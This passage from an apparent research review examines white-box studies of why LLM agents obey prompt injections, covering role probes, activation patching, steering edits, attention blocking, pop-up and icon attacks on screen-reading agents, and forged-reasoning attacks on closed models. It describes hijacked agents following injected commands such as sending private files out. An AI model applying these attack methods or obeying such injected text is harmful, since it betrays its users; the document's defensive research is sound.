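It is less clear that the probe detected the standing of the text. Both versions of the command appear in the user's own message, and the probe reads the state at the last token before the reply. By then the model may already represent whether it is about to execute the command or summarise it. The probe also worked on unseen families of phrasing (0.951 for Qwen and 0.943 for Llama), which makes dependence on particular words unlikely, but it could still be detecting the planned action. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports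 a signal of that kind, with probes that distinguished a model carrying out the original task from one carrying out the injected task, across several models and attack templates.

The distinction appears early in the network. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues trained probes on invented tool outputs and tested them on a template the probes had not seen. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, accuracy rose from 50% at layer 0 to 100% at layer 4.

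### Where changing the state changes the choice

To find out where a change of state affects behaviour, Yu and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator, and the model had to reply with the tool's name. They copied the last token's state from the weather prompt into the calculator prompt and measured the margin

m = z(weather) − z(calculator)

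where z is the model's raw score for each name. The choice flips when m goes from negative to positive. They repeated the test while exchanging only the part of the state along the role direction, which runs from the average state for data to the average state for instructions. As a control, they exchanged everything except that part. The table gives the shift in m for Qwen-2.5-7B, with the share of choices that flipped in brackets.

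| Layer | Full state exchanged | Only the role part | All but the role part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 (0%) | 0.08 (0%) | 0.06 (0%) |
| 12 | 0.22 (0%) | 0.11 (0%) | 0.12 (0%) |
| 16 | 1.21 (0%) | 0.84 (0%) | 0.41 (0%) |
| 18 | 34.42 (100%) | 28.51 (82%) | 5.23 (4%) |
| 20 | 41.05 (100%) | 33.26 (96%) | 6.81 (6%) |
| 22 | 47.11 (100%) | 38.64 (98%) | 7.52 (7%) |

Researchers can thus read the role from the model's states many layers before an edit along the role direction affects the choice. The early states may still matter, because after a patch at layer 8, another 20 layers can use the recipient prompt's information at all the other tokens to rebuild the original answer. By layer 18, the model seems to have collected the information it needs at the last token, so the effect of a patch there persists.

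The role part is one number out of several thousand, but it accounts for about 83% of the shift at layer 18. This is surprising because both prompts in a pair are instructions and differ only in the tool they need. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate a difference in role. In late layers, the direction may also carry information about the upcoming action. If so, the jump at layer 18 shows where the model selects a tool, not where it misclassifies data as an instruction.

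When the researchers swapped full states in Llama-3.1-8B, the shift jumped similarly, from 2.3 at layer 14 to 14.3 at layer 16 of 32. They isolated the role part only in Qwen.

### Changing the outcome of real attacks

Yu and colleagues then used AgentDojo, where an attack counts as successful if the agent completes the attacker's goal. They paired runs from its Slack tasks, which simulate a workplace chat. Both runs in a pair had the same user task and the same frame around the tool output, but the injection hijacked the agent in only one of them.

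At layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B, copying the hijacked state into the resisted runs raised their attack success rate (ASR) to 65.4%. Copying the resisted state into the hijacked runs lowered their ASR to 15.2%. Three controls on the resisted runs (a random direction, a random state from the same layer and a patch at a different token) produced ASRs between 5.6% and 7.5%. The differences are large, but the paper does not give the number of pairs, so the uncertainty around these rates is unknown.

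The swap shows that the state just before the action is enough to redirect many attacks, but it doesn't explain why one agent obeyed. A full state from a hijacked run may already contain the choice of the attacker's tool, in which case the patch just copies that choice into the other run.

For edits that need no donor, the researchers averaged the states from hijacked runs, subtracted the average from resisted ones and scaled the result to length 1. They pushed against this direction only when a state lay further along it than harmless prompts usually do:

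h → h − λ · max(0, h·d − μ) · d

Here μ is the average for harmless prompts. With the strength λ set to 32, a state that exceeds μ by x ends up below it by 31x, so the edit does much more than erase the excess.

They tested several edits on 240 new Slack runs that had played no part in finding the direction.

| Edit to Qwen-2.5-7B | ASR on Slack tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| Role direction, layer 20 | 33.8% |
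| Random direction, layer 20 | 34.2% |
| Control edit at layer 8 | 33.3% |
| Direction from hijacked and resisted Slack runs, layer 20 | 21.2% |
| The same, for families of attack left out of training | 24.6% |

The role direction, which had been effective in the tool-choice test, made almost no difference. But when the researchers applied it unchanged to 192 other AgentDojo runs, it still separated hijacked runs from resisted ones, with an AUROC of 0.727 at layer 20 and 0.835 at layer 24.

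That correlation fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that a hijacked agent has misperceived data as an instruction. The failed edit counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which moving the state back towards "data" should be enough to stop the hijacking. But the edit may have been in the wrong place. On simpler, invented attacks, pushing the state at layer 24 lowered ASR from 46% to 26%.

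The direction that worked was derived from outcomes, so it contains anything that tends to differ between an agent about to obey and one about to refuse. The random control is also imperfect because the push grows with the excess x, which would usually be smaller along a random direction. The control may therefore have differed in the strength of the push as well as its direction.

The effect of an edit depended heavily on its location. On a separate set of 96 runs that were easier to hijack, an edit at the last token before the action reduced the ASR from 84.4% to 31.3%. An edit over the injected text reduced it to 28.1%, but one at a random token left it at 83.3%. The figures for Llama were nearly the same. Both models still completed about 95% of users' tasks when there was no attack, so the edits had not simply disabled them.

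A single edit could fail in runs with three or more steps, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 38.6% with the edit at layer 20 but 84.1% with the same edit at layer 24. The injected text stays in the agent's context across steps, so later layers may read it again after the edit. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 reduced ASR to 32.3% across all 96 runs, and editing the last token at both layer 20 and layer 22 reduced it to 27.1%.

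### Directions that work for only one source of text

A general explanation of prompt injection should apply wherever the injected text comes from. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated separate directions for invented tool outputs, Slack tasks and an agent's long-term memory, and each direction worked on the source it was estimated from.

| Source of the injection | ASR without an edit | ASR with that source's direction |
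|---|---|---|
| Invented tool outputs | 85.2% | 15.4% |
| Slack tasks | 33.3% | 21.8% |
| Long-term memory | 62.4% | 18.5% |

Directions from other sources had much weaker effects, and the direction from tool outputs barely changed the Slack and memory rates. Even two parts of AgentDojo, Slack and office tasks, did not share a direction. In a related test, a direction from Slack lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on office tasks only from 31.2% to 30.5%, and a direction from office tasks lowered ASR on Slack from 34.6% to 32.2%.

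Probes generalised far better than edits. When the researchers removed the part of each state that identified the source of the text, the AUROC for reading the role fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. A model can apparently represent the role in much the same way across settings, even though the edit that stops an attack depends on the setting.

Agents may obey injections from different sources through different internal mechanisms, or each direction may partly reflect details of particular tasks, such as the actions that attackers request in Slack tasks. The direction from tool outputs reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 85.1% to 8.5%, but reduced that of attacks that concealed their meaning only from 74.2% to 62.1%. This difference suggests that the direction partly reflects superficial features.

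Similar failures occur outside prompt injection. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) that pass three tests: removing the head damages a behaviour, its activation encodes the relevant information, and restoring it repairs the damage. Researchers often take these results as proof of the head's role. Quirke also tested whether the same activation can carry the computation into another prompt, and a head can pass the first three tests but fail this one.

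### Blocking attention to the injected text

Other researchers look for the cause in attention. Hung, Ko and colleagues, in *Attention Tracker*, described a "distraction effect", in which certain attention heads shift from the original instruction to the injected one. They used this to detect attacks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains the detector's focus score as the attention on the user's instruction divided by the attention on the instruction and data together:

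focus = A(instruction) / [A(instruction) + A(data)]

The detector uses the heads where this score falls most clearly during an attack. The paper points out that this selection assumes attacks only ever draw attention away from the instruction.

There is also reason to doubt that attention reflects influence. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* examined how a 7-billion-parameter model used the true topic of a request. On a normal prompt, the tokens just before the reply accounted for only 6% to 8% of the attention to that topic, but that attention carried most of the topic's causal effect. When the researchers planted a false topic, attention to the true one rose to 2.0–3.4 times its normal level, yet the model wrote about the false one.

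*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of attention by intervening on it. The study used 90 AgentDojo attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, of which 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed. Successful injections drew more attention than failed ones in the middle and later layers. The researchers chose the five layers with the largest difference (31, 35, 39, 43 and 47 of 64) and prevented the last token from attending to the injected text in those layers while the model wrote its reply. They counted a case as reversed if the harmful tool call disappeared.

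| Layers where the model could not attend to the injection | Successful attacks reversed |
|---|---|
| 31 to 47 (five layers) | 9 of 28 |
| 3 to 27 (seven layers) | 4 of 28 |
| 51 to 63 (four layers) | 3 of 28 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the middle group is the causal location. Blocking seven early layers did less than blocking five middle ones, which gives the comparison some support, but the counts are very small. Nine of 28 is 32%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 51%, and the interval for four of 28 runs from about 6% to 31%.

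Every condition used the same 28 attacks, which allows a more sensitive comparison. The p-value would be lowest if the nine attacks that the middle block reversed included all four that the early block reversed. The two conditions would then differ on five attacks, and an exact test would give p = 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06. With less overlap, p would be higher. For the comparison with late layers, the lowest possible p is about 0.03. The researchers also used the same attacks to select the five layers, which may make the result look stronger than it is.

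Nineteen of the 28 attacks still succeeded with the block in place. The researchers masked only the last token's attention and didn't alter the layers in between, so information from the injection could still reach that token by other routes. Attention in these five layers probably contributes to some successes, but the experiment gives no reason to think it accounts for most of them.

They also steered attention by adding a constant b to the scores of the injected tokens in the same five layers. If the injection has a share A of a head's attention, its new share is

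A′ = A·eᵇ / (A·eᵇ + 1 − A)

When A is 10%, b = +1 raises the share to 23% and b = +10 raises it to over 99.9%. Of the 32 failed attacks, 5 succeeded at +1 and 15 at +10. The +1 result is more informative, because at +10 these heads attend to almost nothing except the injection. Setting b = −10 reversed 10 of the 28 successes, about as many as a full block did. The researchers report no steering experiments in other layers, so these results do not show that these five layers are special.

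### Why the two patching results differ

Chen and colleagues also tried activation patching, which changed very few outcomes. Their attack software had rewritten each injection over several rounds. In 28 cases, they swapped the last token's state between the run with the first version and the run with the final version. Putting the first version's state into the final run changed 1 of the 28 outcomes, and the reverse changed 2. This appears to conflict with the results of the swaps in Slack runs.

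| | Yu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen-2.5-7B, 28 layers | Qwen3.5-27B, 64 layers |
| Source of the two states | A hijacked run and a resisted run | The first and final versions of one attack |
| Layers | 20 | 31, 35, 39, 43 and 47 |
| Result | ASR of 65.4% in resisted runs, 15.2% in hijacked runs | 1 and 2 of 28 outcomes changed |

The most important difference is probably how the studies chose which states to swap. Yu and colleagues picked runs that had ended in opposite ways, while Chen and colleagues paired versions of an attack and do not report how many of the first versions had failed. If the first version had already worked, both states lead to the same tool call, and swapping them should change nothing.

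The two models may also make the decision at different points. In the tool-choice test, Qwen-2.5-7B had to name a tool in its next token. Qwen3.5-27B could write up to 512 tokens and could attend to the injected text as it generated them. The attention block stayed on throughout, whereas a patch at the end of the prompt replaces the state only there. The longer AgentDojo runs showed that the effect of an edit at one token can fade.

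Depth explains less of the difference between the two models, because layer 20 of 28 in the smaller model and layer 47 of 64 in the larger one are at similar relative depths (71% and 73%). The action may still be determined at different depths in the two models.

So the results don't contradict each other. They would if somebody swapped states between successful and failed attacks in Qwen3.5-27B, tested the late layers one by one, and still found no effect. The existing null result is also imprecise, since 2 of 28 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 23%.

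Chen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that rewriting an injection improves it by redistributing attention and not by shifting the model's representations. But these explanations don't exclude each other, because attention affects the reply only by changing hidden states. If the redistribution matters, some hidden state must also change.

They also report that the average states for successful and failed attacks had a cosine similarity above 0.95, which they take as a sign that the states hardly differ. But two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, and the difference between them is nearly a third as long as either one. That difference is large enough to include a direction like the one that worked on Slack.

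The evidence from Qwen-2.5-7B is statistically stronger. In the 96 runs used to compare locations, the edit at the last token stopped 51 attacks and caused none. Many of these runs probably share user tasks and attackers' goals, so there are fewer than 96 independent tests, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a result of 51 to 0.

### What training to rank instructions changes

Developers try to reduce injection by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt and the user outrank text from tools. With open weights, researchers can compare a model before and after training, a comparison missing from the debate about safety training and the virus-alert pop-ups.

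*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after general instruction tuning. A probe at layer 1 perfectly separated 300 injections from 60 ordinary requests in both versions. After tuning, compliance with the injections fell from 65% to 28%, and the difference between the model's average states for the contrasted cases grew by 74% at layer 32. The paper concludes that the model can already represent injections after its initial training on text, and that later training suppresses compliance.

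If that is right, the untuned model has the relevant information and obeys anyway. However, the model has processed very little context by layer 1, where the probe scored perfectly, so the probe could be recognising the typical wording of an attack. That would not show that the model understands who wrote the text. When the researchers used harmless texts that were harder to tell from injections, AUROC at the same layer fell to 0.888.

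Studies of hierarchy training have mostly looked at attention. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) labels each token with its source. In one attack example, the ordinary model attended strongly to neighbouring tokens, while the model with labels spread its attention over the full instructions. The paper argues that the focus on neighbouring tokens made the ordinary model more susceptible. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern, also from a single example. Both papers looked at layer 0, where a token's representation does not yet include information from the rest of the prompt, and a pattern in one example may not recur in others.

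*HIPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model follow the instruction hierarchy. It measures how much attention the last token gives to the system prompt and to the user's message, and how far back in the prompt that attention reaches. The paper warns that attention weights do not strictly prove causation. Training alters the whole network, so a shift in attention may be a side effect of the change that made the model more obedient to its system prompt. Researchers could test this by giving the trained model its attention pattern from before training and checking whether its old behaviour returns.

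### Small models from 2024

Yu and colleagues published in October 2026 but studied model generations from 2024. The largest model in their main experiments, Google's Gemma-2-9B, has 9 billion parameters. The paper's experiments took only about 80 GPU-hours in total. Qwen3.5-27B is newer and larger, but it is still a far weaker desktop agent than the best closed models.

Limited capability is not the main problem in these experiments, because the models could name a tool and fill in its arguments. In one set of runs they completed more than four-fifths of the attackers' goals, which gave researchers plenty of successful attacks to examine. In a scan of six models, Yu and colleagues found that the attack success rate ranged from 27.1% for Llama-3.1-8B to 47.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B, although both completed every harmless task. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 37.1% at 3 billion parameters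 to 47.0% at 7 billion, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Size alone does not explain how vulnerable these models are, and their training probably matters more.

Differences in training are also the main reason that results from older models may not hold for newer ones. The Qwen3-4B comparison suggests that later training can change whether a model obeys an injection while leaving it able to represent one. If so, the link between representing an injection and obeying it is what is most likely to differ in a newer model. A map of that link in Qwen-2.5-7B may therefore not apply to many current models, which developers have prepared more thoroughly against injections. The finding that role is readable may hold up better, since the untuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B showed it too, with an AUROC of 0.887 after the researchers had removed information about the source.

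An edit at the last token before the action works well when the model answers at once, but newer agents often reason in writing first, and hundreds of tokens may come between reading the injection and calling a tool. In Jia and colleagues' replays of Qwen3-8B, what the agent had read determined less of the outcome when reasoning was on. Researchers would have to trace a reasoning agent's decision across all that text, and a single layer and token may no longer be the right place to look for it.

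## White-box experiments on open-weight agents that read screens

Experiments on tool-calling agents do not explain why pop-ups worked on the screen-reading agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024. Researchers have since run white-box experiments on open-weight models that read screenshots. They can now change how such a model responds to a pop-up, but they have not shown why the model clicks on it.

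### What images add to the problem

An attacker's content is harder to isolate in a screenshot than in a text prompt. The model's vision encoder splits the screenshot into small patches and turns them into tokens for the language model. In Qwen2-VL, one image token covers about 28 by 28 pixels, so it can contain both the edge of a pop-up and part of the page behind it. The encoder also passes information between patches before the language model receives the tokens, so if researchers block attention to the tokens where the pop-up appears, the language model may still receive information about it from other tokens.

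Vision encoders also differ in how they handle text. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) compared images with and without embedded text. In the deeper layers of CLIP, the encoder used by LLaVA, the text drew a disproportionate share of attention. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder still represented the rest of the image well, which the paper attributes to training on images that naturally contain text. A white-box study that examines only the language model would miss this difference.

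*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes screenshots as inherently vulnerable to distractions such as pop-ups and argues that the structure of an accessibility tree helps an agent deal with them. But the 2024 pop-up attacks worked almost as well on GPT-4 Turbo when it also received the tree, in which the attacker had also planted text.

The agent must also turn its decision into a position on the screen. *V2P* (2025) found that models using attention to locate buttons attend partly to the background and do not distinguish well between a button's centre and its edge. A click on a pop-up can therefore result from a bad decision or from missing the intended target.

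### Icons that attract clicks without giving instructions

An attacker can make an agent miss the correct button without giving it any instruction. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added harmless icons from real interfaces to 885 screenshots, limiting any overlap with the correct button. They made up to 15 attempts per screenshot against each model and counted the attack as successful if the model missed the correct button at least once.

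The open-weight UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed on 33.0% of screenshots when another model chose the icons, compared with about 7.6% when the icons were random. The figures for the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 22.2% and 3.2%. Claude's miss rate was nearly the same (21.9%) when the icons were chosen using a different open-weight model, GUI-Owl-7B, so the attack did not depend on the peculiarities of one model.

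Yang and colleagues continued testing after the first miss and counted clicks on the planted icon itself, because a miss alone doesn't show that the icon attracted the click. UI-TARS clicked the planted icon in 22.7% of the later attempts, compared with 0.75% for random icons.

Yang and colleagues call this effect causal, which is justified at the input level because changing the icons changed the clicks, but they did not examine the models' internal states. Their result is still relevant to pop-ups because an icon contains no command that an agent could mistake for the user's. Some wrong clicks can therefore happen without the agent obeying a command or confusing who is speaking. However, blank pop-ups attracted almost no clicks in 2024, which suggests that an unexpected object has to look relevant to the task.

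### How LaSM compared attention

Yan and Zhang (*LaSM*, 2025) examined how open-weight models, mainly Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, process pop-ups internally. They added each of 12 styles of pop-up to 200 screenshots, producing 2,400 altered screenshots. The styles combined three sizes, black or red text, and two kinds of message. One kind told the agent to disregard its instructions, and the other appeared to relate to the user's request. The largest pop-ups covered nearly the whole screen.

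Yan and Zhang required the model to name the button it would click, and counted a defence as successful only if it chose the icon that closed the pop-up.

For each layer, they calculated how strongly the last token before the answer attended to each part of the screenshot. They took a three-by-three patch of this attention map around the close icon or the "confirm" button and wrote its nine values as a list v. They then compared the lists from two runs using cosine similarity:

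similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

Some pairs consisted of two correct answers, and others of one correct and one incorrect answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the similarity was close to 1 for both kinds of pair until about layer 21. It fell in layers 21 to 26, more so for the mixed pairs.

Cosine similarity compares the pattern of attention within the patch, not the total amount. If the close icon received ten times as much attention in one run as in another, with the same pattern, the similarity would still be 1. The earlier layers may therefore have differed in the total amount of attention, which this comparison could not detect.

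### Why changing the layers that differed made things worse

Yan and Zhang first strengthened layers 21 to 26, where attention had differed most, by multiplying their weights by 1.1, but the agent became worse at closing pop-ups.

They then scaled all 28 layers and gradually narrowed the range to find where scaling produced the most correct answers. They settled on layers 7 to 18, where the attention patterns had looked almost identical in correct and incorrect runs. On a set of pop-up screenshots from an earlier study, scaling these layers raised the success rate from 8.05% to 84.80%.

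One explanation is that the difference in attention appeared after the model had largely made its choice. If the middle layers had already made "confirm" the more likely answer, the last token might attend to that button in layers 21 to 26 because the model was about to name it. The attention pattern would then be a result of the choice, and strengthening those layers could reinforce the mistake. Yan and Zhang's other measurements fit this explanation. Scaling layers 7 to 18 increased attention to the close icon, whereas scaling layers 21 to 26 reduced it.

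The experiment doesn't prove that the mistake begins in layers 7 to 18. The search chose those layers because scaling them improved the answers, but a change in one part of a model can compensate for a fault elsewhere. Copying states from correct runs into incorrect ones, layer by layer, would test more directly where the mistake begins.

The best range of layers also changed with further training. For OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained specifically to operate interfaces, the search selected layers 15 to 21, only four of which were in the range selected for Qwen2-VL-7B.

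### What the scaling changed

Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward step, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Yan and Zhang's equation multiplies each step's output by 1.1, but they write that they multiplied every weight matrix in both steps, which is a larger change. An attention score depends on two of these matrices, so it grows by a factor of about 1.1² = 1.21, and attention concentrates more on the tokens that already score highest. The information attention carries also passes through two scaled matrices. The MLP's output depends on three, so it grows by a factor of roughly 1.1³ = 1.33.

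Yan and Zhang also scaled the attention and MLP steps separately. The success rate fell from 8.05% with no scaling to 0.95% with attention alone and 0.47% with the MLP alone. It rose only when they scaled both together. They conclude that the two steps have to stay in balance, but the result weakens their broader claim that misaligned attention is a core vulnerability. If misaligned attention were the whole problem, strengthening attention in the right layers should have helped somewhat, unless it also strengthened attention to the pop-up.

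The prompt is another possible explanation. It listed four example answers, and the first, the close icon, was also the answer scored as correct. When Yan and Zhang raised the scaling factor to 1.3, the model began to repeat that example over and over. A factor of 1.1 may have pushed the model less strongly in the same direction, making it more likely to copy the example whether or not it understood the pop-up. Changing the order of the examples would test this.

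Copying cannot explain all the results, though. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B used its own prompt, which required coordinates, and scaling improved its performance too.

### From single screenshots to whole tasks

The first version of the paper gives these average success rates for Qwen2-VL-7B, in per cent.

| Defence | Message unrelated to the request | Message related to the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 15.8 |
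| LaSM (layers 7 to 18 scaled) | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| The more specific warning from the 2024 study | 98.4 | 80.8 |
| A hint to close the page if nothing is useful | 98.0 | 78.5 |
| The hint and LaSM together | 99.3 | 99.6 |

In the first version, LaSM raised LLaVA's scores from below 20% for both kinds of message to 43.8% and 37.4%. A revised version reports increases from 18.9% and 14.8% to 66.4% and 68.3%. The introduction claims success above 95% for every style of pop-up, but Qwen2-VL-7B scored between 46.0% and 85.5% with LaSM alone.

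A written warning worked better than scaling the model's weights with LaSM, but the test favoured the warning. Every screenshot contained a pop-up, and the warning named almost exactly the action that counted as success. Adding LaSM to the warning still raised the success rate by 21.1 points for messages related to the request.

Without a defence, messages related to the request were more effective, which agrees with the 2024 result for the hook. Yan and Zhang also argue that visually prominent pop-ups mislead the model more. They cite a fall in the success rate from 44.0% with black text to 12.0% with red text, but the first figure is for small pop-ups and the second is for large ones. At the same size, colour had no consistent effect. Red text raised the rate from 44.0% to 51.0% for small pop-ups, but lowered it from 64.5% to 49.0% for medium ones and from 15.5% to 12.0% for large ones.

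For a test on longer tasks, Yan and Zhang took 224 recorded Android tasks that OS-Atlas-Pro-7B could complete without a pop-up and inserted one pop-up into each. LaSM raised the share of completed tasks from 18.75% to 30.36% (from 42 tasks to 68) when the pop-up was at the top of the screen, but by only about three percentage points when it was in the middle.

With LaSM, the agent closed the pop-up at the top in 41.9% of tasks, or about 94, but made a mistake elsewhere in about 26 of those. Without LaSM, it closed the pop-up in 19.61% of tasks and completed nearly all of those. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that scaling seems to cause new errors elsewhere in the task. The test used recorded screenshots, so it could not show how one wrong click would affect later screens.

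### How much of the 2024 result LaSM explains

The two pop-up studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Yan and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five closed models | Open-weight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters |
| Input | Screenshots, sometimes with tags and an accessibility tree | Screenshots |
| Pop-ups | In empty space, usually with a target to click | Often over the page, with "confirm" and close buttons |
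| Tasks | Running desktop software and websites | Mostly single screenshots, plus recorded phone tasks |
| Answer | An action aimed at coordinates or a tag | Mostly a button's name |
| Measure | Share of steps in which the agent clicks the pop-up | Share of screenshots on which the model closes the pop-up |

An agent can resist the attack under the 2024 measure but fail under the later one, for example by ignoring a small pop-up and clicking the button its user wanted. This happened in the Android tasks, where the agent almost always ignored a pop-up that appeared while it was typing. But the 2024 measure would count a click on a close icon inside the pop-up as a success for the attacker.

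LaSM therefore explains little of the 2024 result. It confirms that a message related to the user's request is more effective, and shows that adjusting the middle layers can change how some small models respond. It does not show whether those models mistook the pop-up's message for the user's instruction or recognised its source and obeyed anyway. Most of its tests also removed the need to aim, and that need probably affected some of the 2024 results.

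### A near-perfect probe that detects text in a banner

A limited search found few other white-box studies of attacks on screen-reading agents. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks and added a banner containing malicious instructions to one screenshot in each. The probe distinguished screenshots with the banner from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998.

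They then changed only the banner's content, keeping its position, font and colour. The table gives the same probe's AUROC for distinguishing each banner from clean screenshots and from the malicious banner.

| Banner | Compared with clean screenshots | Compared with the malicious banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
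| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not reliably tell malicious instructions from gibberish, so its near-perfect score was mostly evidence that it detected text in a banner. It was somewhat better at telling malicious instructions from harmless ones, so it may be somewhat sensitive to meaning. The test set had only 20 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the gibberish comparison is 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference remains possible. Li and colleagues also used only five harmless instructions.

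A probe trained on injections in the accessibility tree and tool outputs scored 0.512 on the visible banners, which is close to guessing. The model may represent injected text differently when it arrives as an image. But the probe may also have learned little about the injections themselves, because Li and colleagues could separate the text-based cases perfectly using four simple measurements, including the change in the prompt's length.

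The probe's labels recorded whether an injection was present, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. The model also barely worked as an agent in this set-up, since only 0.5% of its outputs were valid actions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same model found the correct button on about 11% of the unaltered screenshots. Researchers would need a more capable agent to connect the probe's signal with an attack's success.

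### Tools that could trace a click

Researchers have begun to develop better causal tests for models that take images, mostly outside agent security. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models on images that conflicted with the models' priors. Patching the last token, the usual method for text, left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged. Patching the whole sequence had a much larger effect, which came from the image tokens. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of outputs. Researchers who patch only the last token might therefore wrongly conclude that a pop-up's internal representation does not affect an agent's output.

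Attention can also have a causal role. *Gaze Heads* (2026) changed which parts of an image 100 selected attention heads could attend to, and this redirected the model's description to a chosen part. The method did not work on models whose vision encoder stayed fixed during training, because they had no comparable set of heads. For agents, *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) found that an attack worked better when its training rewarded attention to the planted image. That training also changed the image, so the result does not isolate the effect of attention.

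*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched each of the 1,152 attention heads in the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B. It changed what a head attended to separately from what information the head retrieved, which could help researchers tell whether an agent searched for the wrong button or misread the right one.

Researchers could apply these methods to two screenshots that differ only in a pop-up's wording, where the agent clicks the pop-up in the first and ignores it in the second. They would copy the internal states of the pop-up's image tokens from the first run into the second, then record the button the agent names and the coordinates it produces. If the coordinates moved to the pop-up while the named button stayed the same, the pop-up would be changing where the agent clicks without changing its stated choice.

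## Tests of whether open-weight explanations hold for closed agents

An explanation from white-box experiments applies to a closed agent only if the closed model works the same way. Outsiders have to judge this from the closed model's behaviour, and some kinds of behaviour are much stronger evidence than others.

### Three grades of evidence

An attack working on two models is the weakest evidence that they share a mechanism. In *ChatInject*, for example, injections with markers borrowed from open models often worked on closed ones. But the same attack can succeed for different reasons. One model may misidentify the source of the injected text, while another identifies it correctly and follows the instructions anyway. A failed attack doesn't establish that the mechanisms differ either, because a provider's filter may have stopped it.

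Stronger evidence comes from running the same ablations on the open-weight and closed models and finding that the same changes weaken the attack on both. Suppose rewording an injection makes it fail on both models, while making its argument absurd has no effect on either. An explanation then has to account for both results, which rules out many candidates.

The strongest evidence that an explanation carries over from an open-weight model to a closed one would show that both have the same internal states, and that changing those states changes what both models do. Matching probe readings would not be enough, because a probe may not measure what it was trained to detect. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard injection probe for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also flagged 98% of harmless texts that looked like attacks.

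Outsiders can reach only the first two grades, because an API lets them run attacks and ablations but not compare internal states.

### Role confusion in open-weight models

Ye and colleagues have made the fullest attempt so far to extend an explanation from open models to closed ones. A model's input contains tags that mark each passage as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. They argue that models largely ignore these tags and infer a passage's source from its style or its stated source, which they call role confusion.

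To measure it, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one inside the tags for five roles. The words were the same for every role, so a probe could tell the roles apart only by the tags' effect on the model's internal states. For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role, and "userness" is the probability it gives the user role.

They then measured text whose tags did not match its style. They took messages from 200 real conversations and moved them from user tags to tool tags, as if the messages had arrived in a web page. If the tags determined the role, Userness should have dropped to nearly zero. In the four open-weight models they probed, it fell only from 84–100% to 76–88%.

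This result also has a less dramatic interpretation. A user tag may lead a model to predict the kind of text users write, in which case the probe partly measures whether text resembles a user's writing. User messages resemble it whatever tags surround them, and the model might still represent their source correctly somewhere the probe doesn't measure.

A test with real attacks linked the probe reading to attack success. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers put the same command inside 212 different frames, some of which claimed that it came from the user. In 1,000 attacks, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

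Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for which role the frame claimed. In their regression, a ten-percentage-point rise in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. The probe therefore measured more than the label in the frame.

The evidence is correlational because the researchers changed the frame, not the internal state. A frame could raise Userness and separately make the agent more obedient. When Yu and colleagues edited the internal states of a different model along a similar direction, the success rate of attacks on workplace-chat tasks barely changed. All 1,000 attacks in the frame experiment also targeted a single model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

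Other researchers have had mixed results with these probes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to Qwen and Gemma models and obtained AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82, in an analysis it describes as exploratory. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) built more than 100 versions of the probes for each of two newer open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Even the best version was worse at detecting injections than probes they trained on whole conversations of random tokens.

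Those random-token probes caught over 99% of successful injections with no false alarms. They look for parts of a tool's output that the model represents as coming from someone other than the tool, which is what role confusion predicts. The result therefore supports the role confusion explanation in open models, but it casts doubt on the original instrument.

### Forged reasoning and closed models

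Ye and colleagues could not probe closed models, so they tested them with an attack designed to work only if a model misidentifies who is speaking. The attack adds text that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. A model normally acts on conclusions it has already reached, so it should comply if it mistakes the added text for its own reasoning.

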